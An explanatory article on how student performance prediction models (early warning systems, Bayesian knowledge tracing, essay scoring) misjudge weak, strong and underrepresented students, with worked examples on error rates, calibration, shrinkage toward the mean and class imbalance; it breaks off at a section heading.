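# Bias and fairness in AI prediction of student performance: how models trained on skewed groups of learners misjudge over- and underperforming students

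## What do student prediction models predict, and what counts as an error?

Performance prediction in education means using data about a student to estimate a result that nobody has observed yet, such as a grade, a pass or fail, graduation, mastery of a skill or an essay score. Schools, universities, testing agencies and makers of tutoring software do this, mostly with statistical models that learn from the records of earlier students. Researchers call the field that builds and studies these models educational data mining. A model can be right about most students and still repeatedly misjudge particular groups, such as the weakest and strongest students, or racial, social or language groups that the data represent badly.

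### Four kinds of system

Early warning systems score students by their risk of failing or dropping out, so that staff can step in. By 2015, over half of US public schools had one, according to a federal survey cited in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) describes a simple system that uses attendance, in-school suspensions, credits, grades and recent changes of school, and deliberately excludes race, family income and disability. A logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability) gives each student a dropout risk between 0 and 1. Students above 0.15 count as "at risk", and those at 0.35 or higher as "extremely at risk". The principal usually decides what happens next, and in schools that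 use the system heavily, counselors and teachers see the results too. Other states predict more than dropout. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Early Warning Indicator System (EWIS)*, in use for 2026–27, rates students on milestones from third-grade reading to staying in college.

Course-grade prediction deals with one class at a time. Purdue University's Course Signals, described in *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016), combined a student's background data with activity on the online course platform. It showed the student a traffic light, with green for a high likelihood of success, and left the student to decide what to do. Much of the research uses older and smaller datasets. One popular dataset covers 649 students at two Portuguese schools in 2005–2006, who left school too long ago for anyone to act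 on predictions about them. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) use this dataset in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* to predict whether a final grade will reach the pass mark of 10.

Knowledge tracing in tutoring software uses a student's sequence of right and wrong answers to estimate whether the student has learned a skill. The software itself acts on the estimate. After a run of correct answers on fractions, it may skip the next fractions module. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) notes that this can happen with or without notice to the student.

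Automated essay scoring takes a written answer and returns a score. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that, for the Texas state tests, the Texas Education Agency gathered 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds, and the scoring engine learned from them to assign the score a human would have given. The engine scores every response first, and the agency then sends at least a quarter of them to human scorers, along with responses on which the engine has low confidence. According to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine performs poorly on those low-confidence responses.

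Student prediction models differ in whether their predictions can be checked. A dropout or grade model forecasts an event, and the school eventually sees whether it happened. Mastery of a skill can't be observed directly, so a model that estimates it can be checked only against the student's next answer. An essay-scoring model predicts the score a person would give, so if the human scorers are biased and the model reproduces their scores faithfully, the usual count shows no error. For this reason, Kizilcec and Lee warn against treating human scores as a gold standard, and they raise the same concern about college grades. Dropout is easy to record but may still be the wrong target. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of early warning at an Ontario college, repeats earlier critics' objection that a student's likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable proxy for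 needing help. Researchers still mostly count errors against recorded outcomes because those are the data they have.

### Counting errors among 1,000 students

A model learns from a training population, the students whose records and outcomes its builders already have. Schools then use it on a deployment population, whose outcomes are not yet known. The two populations can be years apart. Wisconsin's model for the eighth-graders of 2020–21 learned from the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16, because builders can't train a graduation model until the students in its data are old enough to graduate. The populations can also come from different places. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that a small district with too few past students may borrow another district's data.

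Suppose a model estimates the risk of failing a course for each of 1,000 new students, and 100 of them go on to fail.

| Predicted risk of failing | Students | Later failed | Later passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 2.5% | 600 | 15 | 585 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. To turn risks into decisions the school needs a threshold, a risk at which it flags a student. If it flags everyone at 30% or more, it flags 150 students. Sixty of them fail. The other 90 pass, and they are the false positives: students flagged who would have succeeded. Among the 850 whom the school does not flag, 810 pass and 40 fail, and those 40 are the false negatives. The usual rates follow:

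- The false positive rate is the share of passing students whom the school flags: 90/900, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of failing students whom it misses: 40/100, or 40%. The true positive rate is the remaining 60%.
- Precision is the share of flags that turn out correct: 60/150, or 40%.
- Accuracy is the share of all students whom the school sorts correctly: (60 + 810)/1,000, or 87%.

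If 10% of students fail, a school that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. When failure is rare, accuracy alone is therefore a very limited measure, because a model that finds no struggling students can be more accurate than one that finds some.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At 10%, the school flags 400 students and misses only 15 of those who fail, but 315 of its flags are wrong. At 60%, it flags 50 students, 20 of them wrongly, and misses 70 who fail. No threshold eliminates both errors, and *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports that schools have no standard for where to set it. Montana's threshold is a dropout risk of 0.15. If the risks are accurate, about five in six students who score 0.16 will not drop out, whether or not they are flagged. Calling those flags errors is slightly unfair, because a flag means only that a student's risk is high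 enough to be worth a look, not that the student will drop out.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates, so that about 70% of the students given a 70% chance of passing do pass. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, because in every row the share of students who fail equals the predicted risk. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks students by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen student who fails has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen student who passes, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one failing and one passing student. The failing student has the higher risk in 65,325 of them and the same risk in 17,100, so the AUC is (65,325 + 8,550)/90,000, or about 0.82. Random ranking would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

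A model can do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every risk in the table would leave the AUC at 0.82 but ruin the calibration. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar problem in Wisconsin, where the state's eighth-grade scores had an AUC of 0.80 (earlier work on the system had estimated 0.86) but consistently understated students' real chances of graduating on time. They call the fault benign because schools use the scores to rank students and the order was roughly right. That seems too generous, because the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for school staff, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, explained a score of 60 as meaning that 60% of very similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. A counselor who took this literally would have thought many students were at greater risk than they were.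 (The department took the scores offline in October 2023.) A model can also rank well and be calibrated. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) reports calibrated university models with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.78, using only what the university knows at enrollment.

Some researchers have criticized AUC as a measure altogether. A reply to them, *AUC is not the problem*, argues that the problem is relying on any single number. The table supports this argument. An AUC of 0.82 seems respectable, but at the 30% threshold the school still misses 40 of the 100 students who fail.

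The names of the two errors swap depending on whether a paper treats success or being "at risk" as the positive label. McConvey and colleagues and Le Quy and colleagues both use success. Le Quy and colleagues give an invented class of 100 in which 20 students fail and the model predicts that 9 of those 20 will pass. This is a false positive rate of 45% under their labels, but it would be a false negative rate of 45% if "at risk" were the positive label.

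### Weak students, underperforming students and groups

A student is weak if their actual result, y, is near the bottom of the range and strong if it is near the top, whatever the model predicted. A student underperforms if y is lower than ŷ, the result the model predicted from the student's record, and overperforms if y is higher than ŷ.

Suppose two students both finish a course with 45 points out of 100, and the model had predicted 44 for one and 65 for the other. Both are weak students, but only the second underperformed relative to the prediction. A classmate who was predicted to get 97 and gets 90 also underperformed, despite being one of the best students in the class. People confuse underperforming with getting low marks partly because teachers use the word that way, and partly because the two overlap. Predictions tend to be closer to the average than results are, so weak students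 often score below their predictions and strong students above them.

Whether a student counts as overperforming also depends on the model. A model that underestimates a student may predict the same student's result correctly once last term's grades are added to its inputs. A false positive is also not necessarily a strong student. All 90 false positives in the table did better than predicted, but some may have passed by a single point.

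Students can also be grouped by race, income, sex or language. McConvey and colleagues describe two students, composites based partly on earlier fieldwork at the college. One is a first-generation student who is managing well, but the model flags her largely because of her postal code and funding source. The other is an international student who is struggling in his third language, but the model scores him as likely to succeed because earlier international students completed at high rates. Group membership led the model to underestimate her and overestimate him. You can't infer from either error how strong or weak the rest of the group is.

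Fairness research has mostly studied groups of this kind. Kizilcec and Lee trace the concern to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and the 1966 Coleman report, which made achievement gaps a focus of reform. Education researchers took up the question after algorithms had already become a public issue in lending, hiring and criminal sentencing. Until then, according to Le Quy and colleagues, the field had cared mainly about how well models predicted. But the groups do not have to be ones the law protects. Kizilcec and Lee mention one study that compared urban, suburban and rural students, and another, by Doroudi and Brunskill, that examined whether a tutoring system was fair to both slow and fast learners. Slow and fast learners are much closer to weak and strong students, whom a comparison by race or sex can miss entirely.

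### What each error costs

In an early warning system, a false negative is a student who needs help but isn't flagged, so nobody calls. McConvey and colleagues describe an international student who appears on no list and whose advisor learns of him only when he fails to register for the next term. A false positive is a student flagged by mistake, which takes up an advisor's time and may stigmatize the student. Kizilcec and Lee add that teachers may lower their expectations of a flagged student and so worsen the student's results. When advising slots are scarce, a student flagged by mistake can also take the place of one who needed help.

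How much harm each kind of error does depends on how the prediction is used. Kizilcec and Lee contrast using dropout predictions to assign a personal tutor with using them to put students on academic probation. A strong student can easily ignore an unneeded tutor, but not probation. In tutoring software, an estimate that is too low keeps a student on exercises they have already mastered, and one that is too high moves them past a skill they still lack. In essay scoring, an error goes directly onto the student's record.

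Lowering the threshold in the table from 30% to 10% finds 25 more students who will fail and flags 225 more who will pass, or nine for each one found. Those extra flags do little harm if they lead to a friendly email, but they are very hard to defend if they make students repeat a year. Let M be the harm of missing a student who fails and F the harm of flagging one who would pass. Flagging a student with risk p makes sense when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which puts the threshold at F/(F + M). A threshold of 10% therefore implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a needless flag, and Montana's 0.15 implies that it is between five and six times as bad, though Montana may not have chosen its threshold this way. Wisconsin chose its cutoff, a score of 78.5, to balance the number of students in each risk category.

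All of this assumes that a flag brings help and that the help works. If it does work, errors become harder to count, because a student who graduates thanks to the flag looks like a false positive in the records. The evidence that the help works is weak. Perdomo and colleagues compared Wisconsin students just on either side of the cutoff and estimated that a high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. Clausen and colleagues found better graduation outcomes where Montana schools used the system intensively, but those schools had chosen to use it and may have differed in other ways. If the help does nothing, students the model misses lose nothing, but students it flags by mistake are still labeled high-risk.

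## Why does a model misjudge the weakest and strongest students?

A model can misjudge weak and strong students because its inputs leave out much of what decides their results, because it applies one rule to students who learn differently, or because so few students fail that it almost never predicts failure. Skewed training data cause only some of these errors, so balancing the data would not remove them all, and it can make some predictions worse.

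### Predictions are less extreme than results

Suppose that good earlier grades add 10 points to a student's final score and poor ones take away 10. Something missing from the model's data, such as an illness or a helpful friend, adds or takes away another 10. The average score is 70, and the four combinations are equally common.

| Earlier grades | Unseen influence | Actual score | Predicted score |
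|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Helpful | 90 | 80 |
| Good | Harmful | 70 | 80 |
| Poor | Helpful | 70 | 60 |
| Poor | Harmful | 50 | 60 |

Students with good earlier grades average 80 and the rest average 60, so the model predicts 80 for everyone in the first group and 60 for everyone in the second. These are the best predictions it can make, but they are 10 points too low for every student who scores 90 and 10 points too high for every student who scores 50. No kind of student is rare in this example, and adding a million more students of the same kinds would not change the predictions.

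This is shrinkage toward the mean. Its size depends on R², the share of the variance in results that the predictions account for. The scores in the table have a variance of 200 and the predictions a variance of 100, so R² is 0.5. For students whose actual score is y, the average prediction is

mean + R² × (y − mean).

Students who score 90 therefore get an average prediction of 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 80, and those who score 50 get 60. With an R² of 0.8, the predictions would be 86 and 54.

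The formula holds because the errors of the best possible predictions are uncorrelated with the predictions themselves. If they were correlated, the model could use that correlation to predict better. Each result is the prediction plus an error, so the covariance of predictions and results equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing this by the variance of the results gives R², which is also the slope of the line from actual results to average predictions. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives the same slope for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. The formula is exact for pass-or-fail outcomes and for normally distributed scores. With other data, the average predictions may curve around the line.

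### Starting from the prediction or from the result

Whether this model is biased depends on which students you average over. Of the students for whom it predicts 80, half score 90 and half score 70, so their average is exactly 80. The predictions of 60 are also right on average. An advisor who groups students by predicted score will therefore correctly find the model calibrated, while a teacher who looks only at the students with the best results will correctly find that it underestimated all of them.

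Researchers disagree about whether to call this pattern a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network that underestimates the highest values and overestimates the lowest, most visibly for the temperature of galactic dust. The paper calls this regression towards the mean and says it is not a bias. Lee and Chen call it a bias. The disagreement is only about the word, but calling the model unbiased can easily mislead a school that wants to know how its best students will do.

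*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts a similar argument half a century ago among people who designed and studied tests. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions from it were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. She compared how students with the same test score went on to perform. Thorndike mentioned almost in passing that a second line could be drawn to estimate the test score from the actual result. Darlington and Cole soon developed the idea that students with the same actual result should have the same chances.

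Darlington expressed these criteria as correlations. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with the actual result, and the test score has a correlation of 0.7 with it. For the test to be fair among students with the same score, the correlation between group and score must be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. For it to be fair among students with the same result, that correlation must be 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. One test can't meet both criteria unless it predicts the result perfectly or group membership has no correlation with the result.

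An advisor who must decide before the result is known can use only the prediction, so calibration is the first property to require. But calibration doesn't protect strong students from a cutoff. If an honors class required a predicted score of 85, nobody would qualify under the model in the table, although a quarter of the students would go on to score 90.

Shrinkage also produces gaps in error between groups. Suppose a placement test measures everyone's knowledge with the same amount of random error, and half of the variance in test scores is error. Two equally large groups have true averages of 80 and 60. A model that uses only the test predicts averages of 75 and 65. It underestimates the stronger group and overestimates the weaker one, which can hide that a student needs help. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove that such a gap persists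 even with infinite data, equal noise for everyone and the same true relation between knowledge and results in both groups. The gap in average error is proportional to the difference between the groups' averages.

They also tried it on the dataset of 649 Portuguese students. As they added random noise to the inputs, a model that wasn't given the students' sex increasingly overestimated one sex and underestimated the other. Giving a model the group as an input brings the average error in each group back to zero, but two students with the same knowledge can then get different predictions because they belong to different groups.

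### What reduces shrinkage

Better inputs reduce shrinkage because they raise R², but adding more students doesn't help once a model has learned how its inputs relate to performance. Lee and Chen show both effects in simulated data. With two informative inputs, the slope from actual to predicted values was 0.67 whether they used 200 cases or 500. With five informative inputs, it was 0.84. Doubling the spread of the random noise cut the two-input slope to about 0.34. For a school, adding last term's grades may improve predictions more than adding ten more years of old records. Some influences, such as an illness in June, still can't be predicted in September.

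A school could also stretch the predictions away from the mean. In the table above, stretching turns 80 into 90 and 60 into 50. The model is then exactly right about the students who score 90 and 50. But among students who score 70, it predicts 90 for half and 50 for the other half. The average squared error doubles from 100 to 200, and students predicted to score 90 average only 80. The squared error also rose when Lee and Chen forced the slope to 1, from 0.25 to 0.37 with two inputs and little noise, and from 0.99 to 3.01 with more noise. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) also reports that correcting the pull toward the mean generally raises the squared error. Stretching makes sense for a researcher who wants to relate predicted scores to something else, which is what Lee and Chen designed their method for, but it is a poor way to decide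 about a single student.

### One rule for students who learn differently

Suppose that 90% of students gain 10 points for each hour of study, the other 10% gain 4, and both groups study for the same range of hours. A model that fits one rate to everyone will estimate 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points per hour. For five hours of study, it predicts a gain of 47 points. The fast learners gain 50, so the model underestimates their gain by 3 points. The slow learners gain 20, so it overestimates theirs by 27.

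The problem is easy to miss because the average error over all students is zero. The slow learners are a tenth of the class but account for nine-tenths of the squared error. The model misjudges fast learners by just as much when they are the minority. With 10% fast learners and 90% slow ones, the common rate is 4.6, and the model underestimates a fast learner's gain over five hours by 27 points.

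If the records don't show who learns slowly, the error comes from missing information, and the common learning rate is the best guess available. Pooling causes the error when the records do show it, for instance in a student's earlier answers, but the model can't use that information. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) describes this as a model that is not flexible enough to fit both groups. Tutoring software that assumes all students learn at the same speed has this problem.

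Fitting a separate rate of points gained per hour for each group solves this problem. Adding only a term for group membership does not, because it shifts a group's predictions by the same amount at every number of hours. If students study for five hours on average, a model with only that term will be right about slow learners at five hours, but at ten hours it will predict a gain of 67 points when they gain 40.

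Giving the slow learners more weight reduces their error but increases the other students' error. If slow learners count as half of the data, the common rate becomes 7, and the model is wrong by 15 points for everyone at five hours, instead of 27 for slow learners and 3 for the others. That may be fairer, but nobody gets a good prediction, and the average squared error over the real class rises from 81 to 225. Reweighting helps even less when the two groups learn in the same way. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study training data in which the groups' shares differ from those where the model is used. They show that if the same predictor is best for both groups, the best weights are the shares in the training data, and other weights add noise without correcting anything.

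Separate rates have a drawback too, because the model must estimate each from fewer students. In a dataset of 200, a 10% minority is 20 people, and a few unusual students can change the group's rate a lot. Adding more students from the minority does reduce this problem.

### When failing is rare

When few students fail, a model that flags nobody still looks accurate. Orooji and Chen (2019), in *Predicting Louisiana Public High School Dropout through Imbalanced Learning Techniques*, had records of 366,806 students, of whom 14,895 dropped out. A model that predicted no dropouts would be 95.94% accurate.

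Even a well-trained model can misjudge the weakest students. A model that aims for the fewest wrong labels predicts "fail" only when a student's risk of failing is above 50%. Suppose 5% of all students fail, and the model correctly identifies some whose risk is eight times as high, or 40%. It still labels each of them "pass", so the labels don't show that these are the students who most need attention.

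Shrinkage makes this more likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, the model was perfectly calibrated, yet its average predicted risk was 30% for students who failed and 8% for those who passed. Flagging students above a 50% risk would catch 30 of the 100 who failed. When an outcome is rare and the inputs are weak, most students who will have that outcome get a predicted risk far below 50%.

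Moving the threshold can help a model find more struggling students. *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes* (DeVore, Yang and Stewart, 2020) used the records of 7,184 physics students at a large US university, 12% of whom got a D or an F. The model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each student. With the usual threshold, it found 20% of the students who got a D or an F. Changing the share of trees that had to vote for that outcome raised this to 46%, but the model still missed over half of them. Moving the threshold changes only how the model uses the information in the votes, which here came from institutional records such as test scores and earlier grades.

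Credit risk models have the same problem. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), four standard models were 87% to 92% accurate on two datasets, but on one dataset, three of the four predicted that no applicant would default.

Where failure is common, the default threshold can do well. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) examines a computing course in which 34.5% of students failed. A logistic regression identified 87% of them at the default threshold of 0.5. At 0.4, it would identify about 92%, but only about half of its flags would be correct. At 0.65, about 70% of its flags would be correct, and it would still identify 81% of the failing students. An instructor can choose among these thresholds without retraining the model.

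Many researchers instead rebalance the training data until passing and failing students are equally common. This makes the model act as if half of all students fail. If 5% actually fail, rebalancing multiplies the predicted odds of failing by 19, so a real risk of 5% appears as 50%, and a real risk of 10% appears as 68%. The students' ranking stays the same. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of rebalancing on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. None improved AUC, and calibration generally got worse. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), calibration suffers more the more strongly one oversamples the rare class. These are not student data, but the same arithmetic applies, and moving the threshold seems the better first step for a school that also wants to use the scores as risk estimates.

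Neither method helps much when the rare students are few in absolute number. One of the two course datasets in *Multi-split Optimized Bagging Ensemble Model Selection for Multi-class Educational Data Mining* (2020) contains 8 weak students among 486. Giving those eight more weight in training doesn't add examples of other ways that students fail. Testing the model is also almost hopeless. If a researcher sets aside a quarter of the students for testing, about two of them will be weak, so the share of weak students that the model identifies can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

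Strong students are also rare if the outcome is a distinction that few achieve. In knowledge tracing, whether the rare answer is right or wrong depends on the question. Most students get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so a model can do fairly well by remembering which questions are which. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?*, found that always guessing a question's more common answer was 67% to 69% accurate on three public datasets. This guess ignores the student's history, and it is wrong when a weak student misses an easy question or a strong student solves a hard one.

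Cui and colleagues then built test sets in which each question had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On these sets, the accuracy of three neural models fell by 10% to 17% on average, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the models succeed largely by memorizing the common answers. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a question's difficulty does help to predict the answer. The new test sets make difficulty useless for prediction, so even an ideal model would have lost accuracy on them. Still, the drop shows that accuracy on ordinary test sets is a poor measure of how much these models have learned about the individual student.

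### Students who leave few traces

Many models learn from what students do online, and disengaged students do little there. *Knowledge Distillation in RNN-Attention Models for Early Prediction of Student Performance* (Leelaluk, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers 219 students in a seven-week programming course at Kyushu University in Japan. The model's inputs included attendance, submitted reports, and reading time and page turns in an electronic textbook. Students with no activity of a given kind received a 0 for it. A student with zero reading time may have given up, but may also know the material already or be reading a friend's printout. These students look the same in the reading logs, though some may fail and others may finish near the top.

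The model was a neural network trained to imitate another network that used data from all seven weeks of the course. With data from the first three weeks, it identified 49% of the students who would end with a C, D or F. Leelaluk and colleagues explain that students meet only a small part of the content in the first weeks, so their behavior reveals little yet. That is plausible, but three more weeks of data raised the figure to only 51%. The extra data mostly reduced false alarms, as the share of flagged students who were in fact at risk rose from about 61% to 80%. Even the network that used all seven weeks of data missed about a third of the at-risk students on average.

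Gaps in the records have a similar effect. If a school fills in a missing test score with the class average, the model treats that student as average on the test, however weak or strong they are. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) examines how the method of filling gaps affects the fairness of predictions about college students, and notes that little was known about this effect.

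Thin data can also affect one group more than another. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model of college success may be less accurate for racially minoritized students because their records contain more errors, the model lacks variables that matter more for them, or the training data includes too few of them who succeeded. Reweighting can't correct a wrong record or supply a missing variable, so a school has to collect better information, for example by asking a teacher about the students whose logs are empty.

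### How much of the harm comes from skewed data?

Skew affects which students are misjudged most because of shrinkage, although it does not cause the shrinkage. Suppose most students do well, so that the mean is 80 instead of 70, and R² is again 0.5. The model overestimates students who score 50 by 15 points and underestimates those who score 100 by only 10. The errors are larger for the weakest students only because their scores are further from the average.

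When a model pools two groups of learners, it makes errors because it uses one rate where it needs two. If the groups are split nine to one, the errors fall on the minority, whereas an even split spreads them across everyone. When an outcome is rare, skew directly causes the model to miss students, but much of the harm comes through a threshold that the school can quickly change. Skew is hardest to correct when it leaves only a few examples to learn from, as with the eight weak students.

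To find out which problem a school has, Chen and colleagues split the difference in error between two groups into parts due to an inflexible model, small samples, and noise, meaning whatever the available inputs can't explain. Only the part due to small samples shrinks as the training data grow. A school can therefore train its model on a quarter of its past students, then half, then all of them, and watch the gap between the groups. If the gap keeps narrowing, data on more students will help. If it stays level, the school needs a more flexible model or better inputs. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the noise differs between groups, no model can make the groups' errors equal without new information, unless it predicts worse than it could for at least one group.

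## What happens when tutoring software assumes that all students learn at one speed?

Tutoring software that assumes one learning speed tends to stop practice too early for slow learners and to give fast learners exercises they don't need. To decide when a student has practiced enough, many programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), a small statistical model that Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. Developers often fit it to all students together, so a slow learner and a fast learner who give the same answers get the same estimate of their knowledge.

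### From answers to an estimate of knowledge

BKT treats each skill separately and assumes that a student either knows it or doesn't. It has four parameters:

- initial knowledge, the probability that a student knows the skill before practicing it;
- the learning rate t, the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one exercise;
- the guess rate g, the probability of a right answer without knowing the skill;
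- the slip rate s, the probability of a wrong answer despite knowing it.

Let L be the current probability that the student knows the skill. After a right answer, the model revises it to

K = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g].

After a wrong answer, it uses

K = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)].

The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise, so the new L is K + (1 − K)t. The model repeats this update after every answer. When L reaches a threshold, typically 0.95, the software treats the skill as mastered and moves on.

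Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) to 200 simulated students, each equally likely to be a slow learner (learning rate 0.05) or a fast learner (0.3). No student knew the skill at the start, and all had guess and slip rates of 0.2. The single model fitted to both groups had a learning rate of 0.096, initial knowledge of 0.071, a guess rate of 0.209 and a slip rate of 0.203.

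Suppose a student gets the first exercise right. Under the pooled model, the probability of knowing the skill and answering correctly is 0.071 × 0.797, or 0.057, and the probability of a lucky guess is 0.929 × 0.209, or 0.194. K is therefore 0.057/(0.057 + 0.194), or 0.23, and the chance of having just learned the skill raises the estimate to 0.30. With more right answers, the estimates grow as follows:

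| Right answers in a row | Pooled parameters | Slow-learner parameters | Fast-learner parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The pooled model ends practice after four right answers. About 16 of 100 slow learners with this record would not know the skill, but the model predicts only 3. One more right answer would have raised the slow-learner estimate to 0.96.

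Fast learners, by contrast, get more practice than they need. If one gets the first exercise wrong and the next three right, the pooled estimate is 0.92, so practice continues. With the fast-learner parameters, the estimate would be 0.99, and the student could move on.

### What Corbett and Anderson saw in their own tutor

Corbett and Anderson noticed both errors in a tutor that taught students to write short programs. According to a passage quoted by Doroudi and Brunskill, above-average students got more remedial exercises than they needed and scored higher on the test than the model predicted. Below-average students got more exercises than the others, but still too few, and scored lower than predicted.

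*Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994) attributes the model's misjudgments of students to its use of group averages for the parameters. Students who made more errors while learning scored lower on the test, with a correlation of −0.64, although errors should have had little relation to scores if everyone had really mastered the material. The paper adds that students who are unusually good at guessing make few errors, but the model overestimates them.

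Corbett and colleagues then tried individual parameters on 20 college students learning the programming language Lisp. After each set of required exercises, the tutor adjusted all four parameters based on the student's errors so far. The second of three tests was the important one, because students had worked to the mastery threshold on everything it covered. Predicted and actual scores on that test correlated at 0.31, whereas the standard model had earlier been completely insensitive to differences between students. With only 20 students, this is weak evidence of improvement, and the plain error count still predicted scores much better, with a correlation of −0.63. The model also predicted that students would solve 87% of the test exercises, but they solved 76%.

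The likely explanation, according to Corbett and colleagues, is that some students had learned rules that worked in the tutor but not on the test. The tutor dropped each programming rule from practice once a student had "mastered" it, which made the remaining exercises easier to guess. Giving each student an individual learning rate can't correct this. Corbett and colleagues suggested keeping mastered rules in later exercises, even though practice would take longer.

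### How many slow learners move on without learning?

To measure the harm, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners, each practicing one skill until they met the stopping rule for mastery. In a simulation, unlike in a classroom, the researcher knows exactly when each student learns the skill. The "extra exercises" in the table are those students did after learning the skill.

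| Stopping rule | Slow learners who had not learned | Fast learners who had not learned | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled BKT | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT with each group's true parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The pooled model wrongly passes 5.5% of slow learners, well below the 16% in the worked example, because fewer than 1% of slow learners begin with four right answers. Most make an early mistake and practice for longer. Using a threshold of 0.95 means accepting that about 5% of students will move on without the skill. In a class with equal numbers of slow and fast learners, the pooled model's rate is only 2.9%, but about 95% of the students it wrongly passes are slow learners.

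The ASSISTments tutoring platform has used a rule of three right answers in a row. This rule has no parameters, but it does worse because it still treats all learners alike. Pooled BKT is at least much fairer than giving everyone the same number of exercises. A school using a fixed amount of practice would have to give students about 46 extra exercises on average to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as it is with pooled BKT.

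Whether 5.5% against 0.3% is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Doroudi and Brunskill consider an outcome equitable if students from different groups end up with the same knowledge, even if some need longer to get there. They call this standard a value judgment and treat wasted practice as a secondary concern. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, also count time, so an equitable tutor teaches every student all the skills in the fewest possible exercises. Requiring five right answers in a row almost meets the first standard but fails the second, because it roughly doubles the extra exercises. The second standard seems closer to what a school wants, since students could spend an hour learning a new skill instead of repeating one they know.

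### When the model of learning is itself wrong

BKT assumes that a student learns a skill all at once. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve gradually, following the additive factor model, in which each exercise raises the log-odds of a right answer by a fixed amount (0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones). BKT can't represent gradual improvement, so fitting it to these students' data produced slip rates of 0.41 to 0.45, meaning that students who know the skill would still get over 40% of the exercises wrong. As a result, the model classified students as having mastered the skill far too early.

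When the pooled model ended practice, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next exercise correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) model to each group lowered these chances to 45% and 56%, so the 11-point gap remained and equity did not improve. Requiring five correct answers in a row raised them to 67% and 76%, which left both groups knowing more, though still 9 points apart.

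Doroudi and Brunskill then used the additive factor model to decide when to stop, re-estimating each student's ability and learning rate after every answer. Slow and fast learners both reached about 96%, which is not very surprising because the simulated students learned exactly as the model assumed. The method also required many exercises, since a typical slow learner in this simulation needs about 100 to reach 95% and a typical fast learner about 50. On students who learned all at once, the same method left only 0.2% of slow learners without the skill but gave them 19 extra exercises each.

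### Do real students differ this much in speed?

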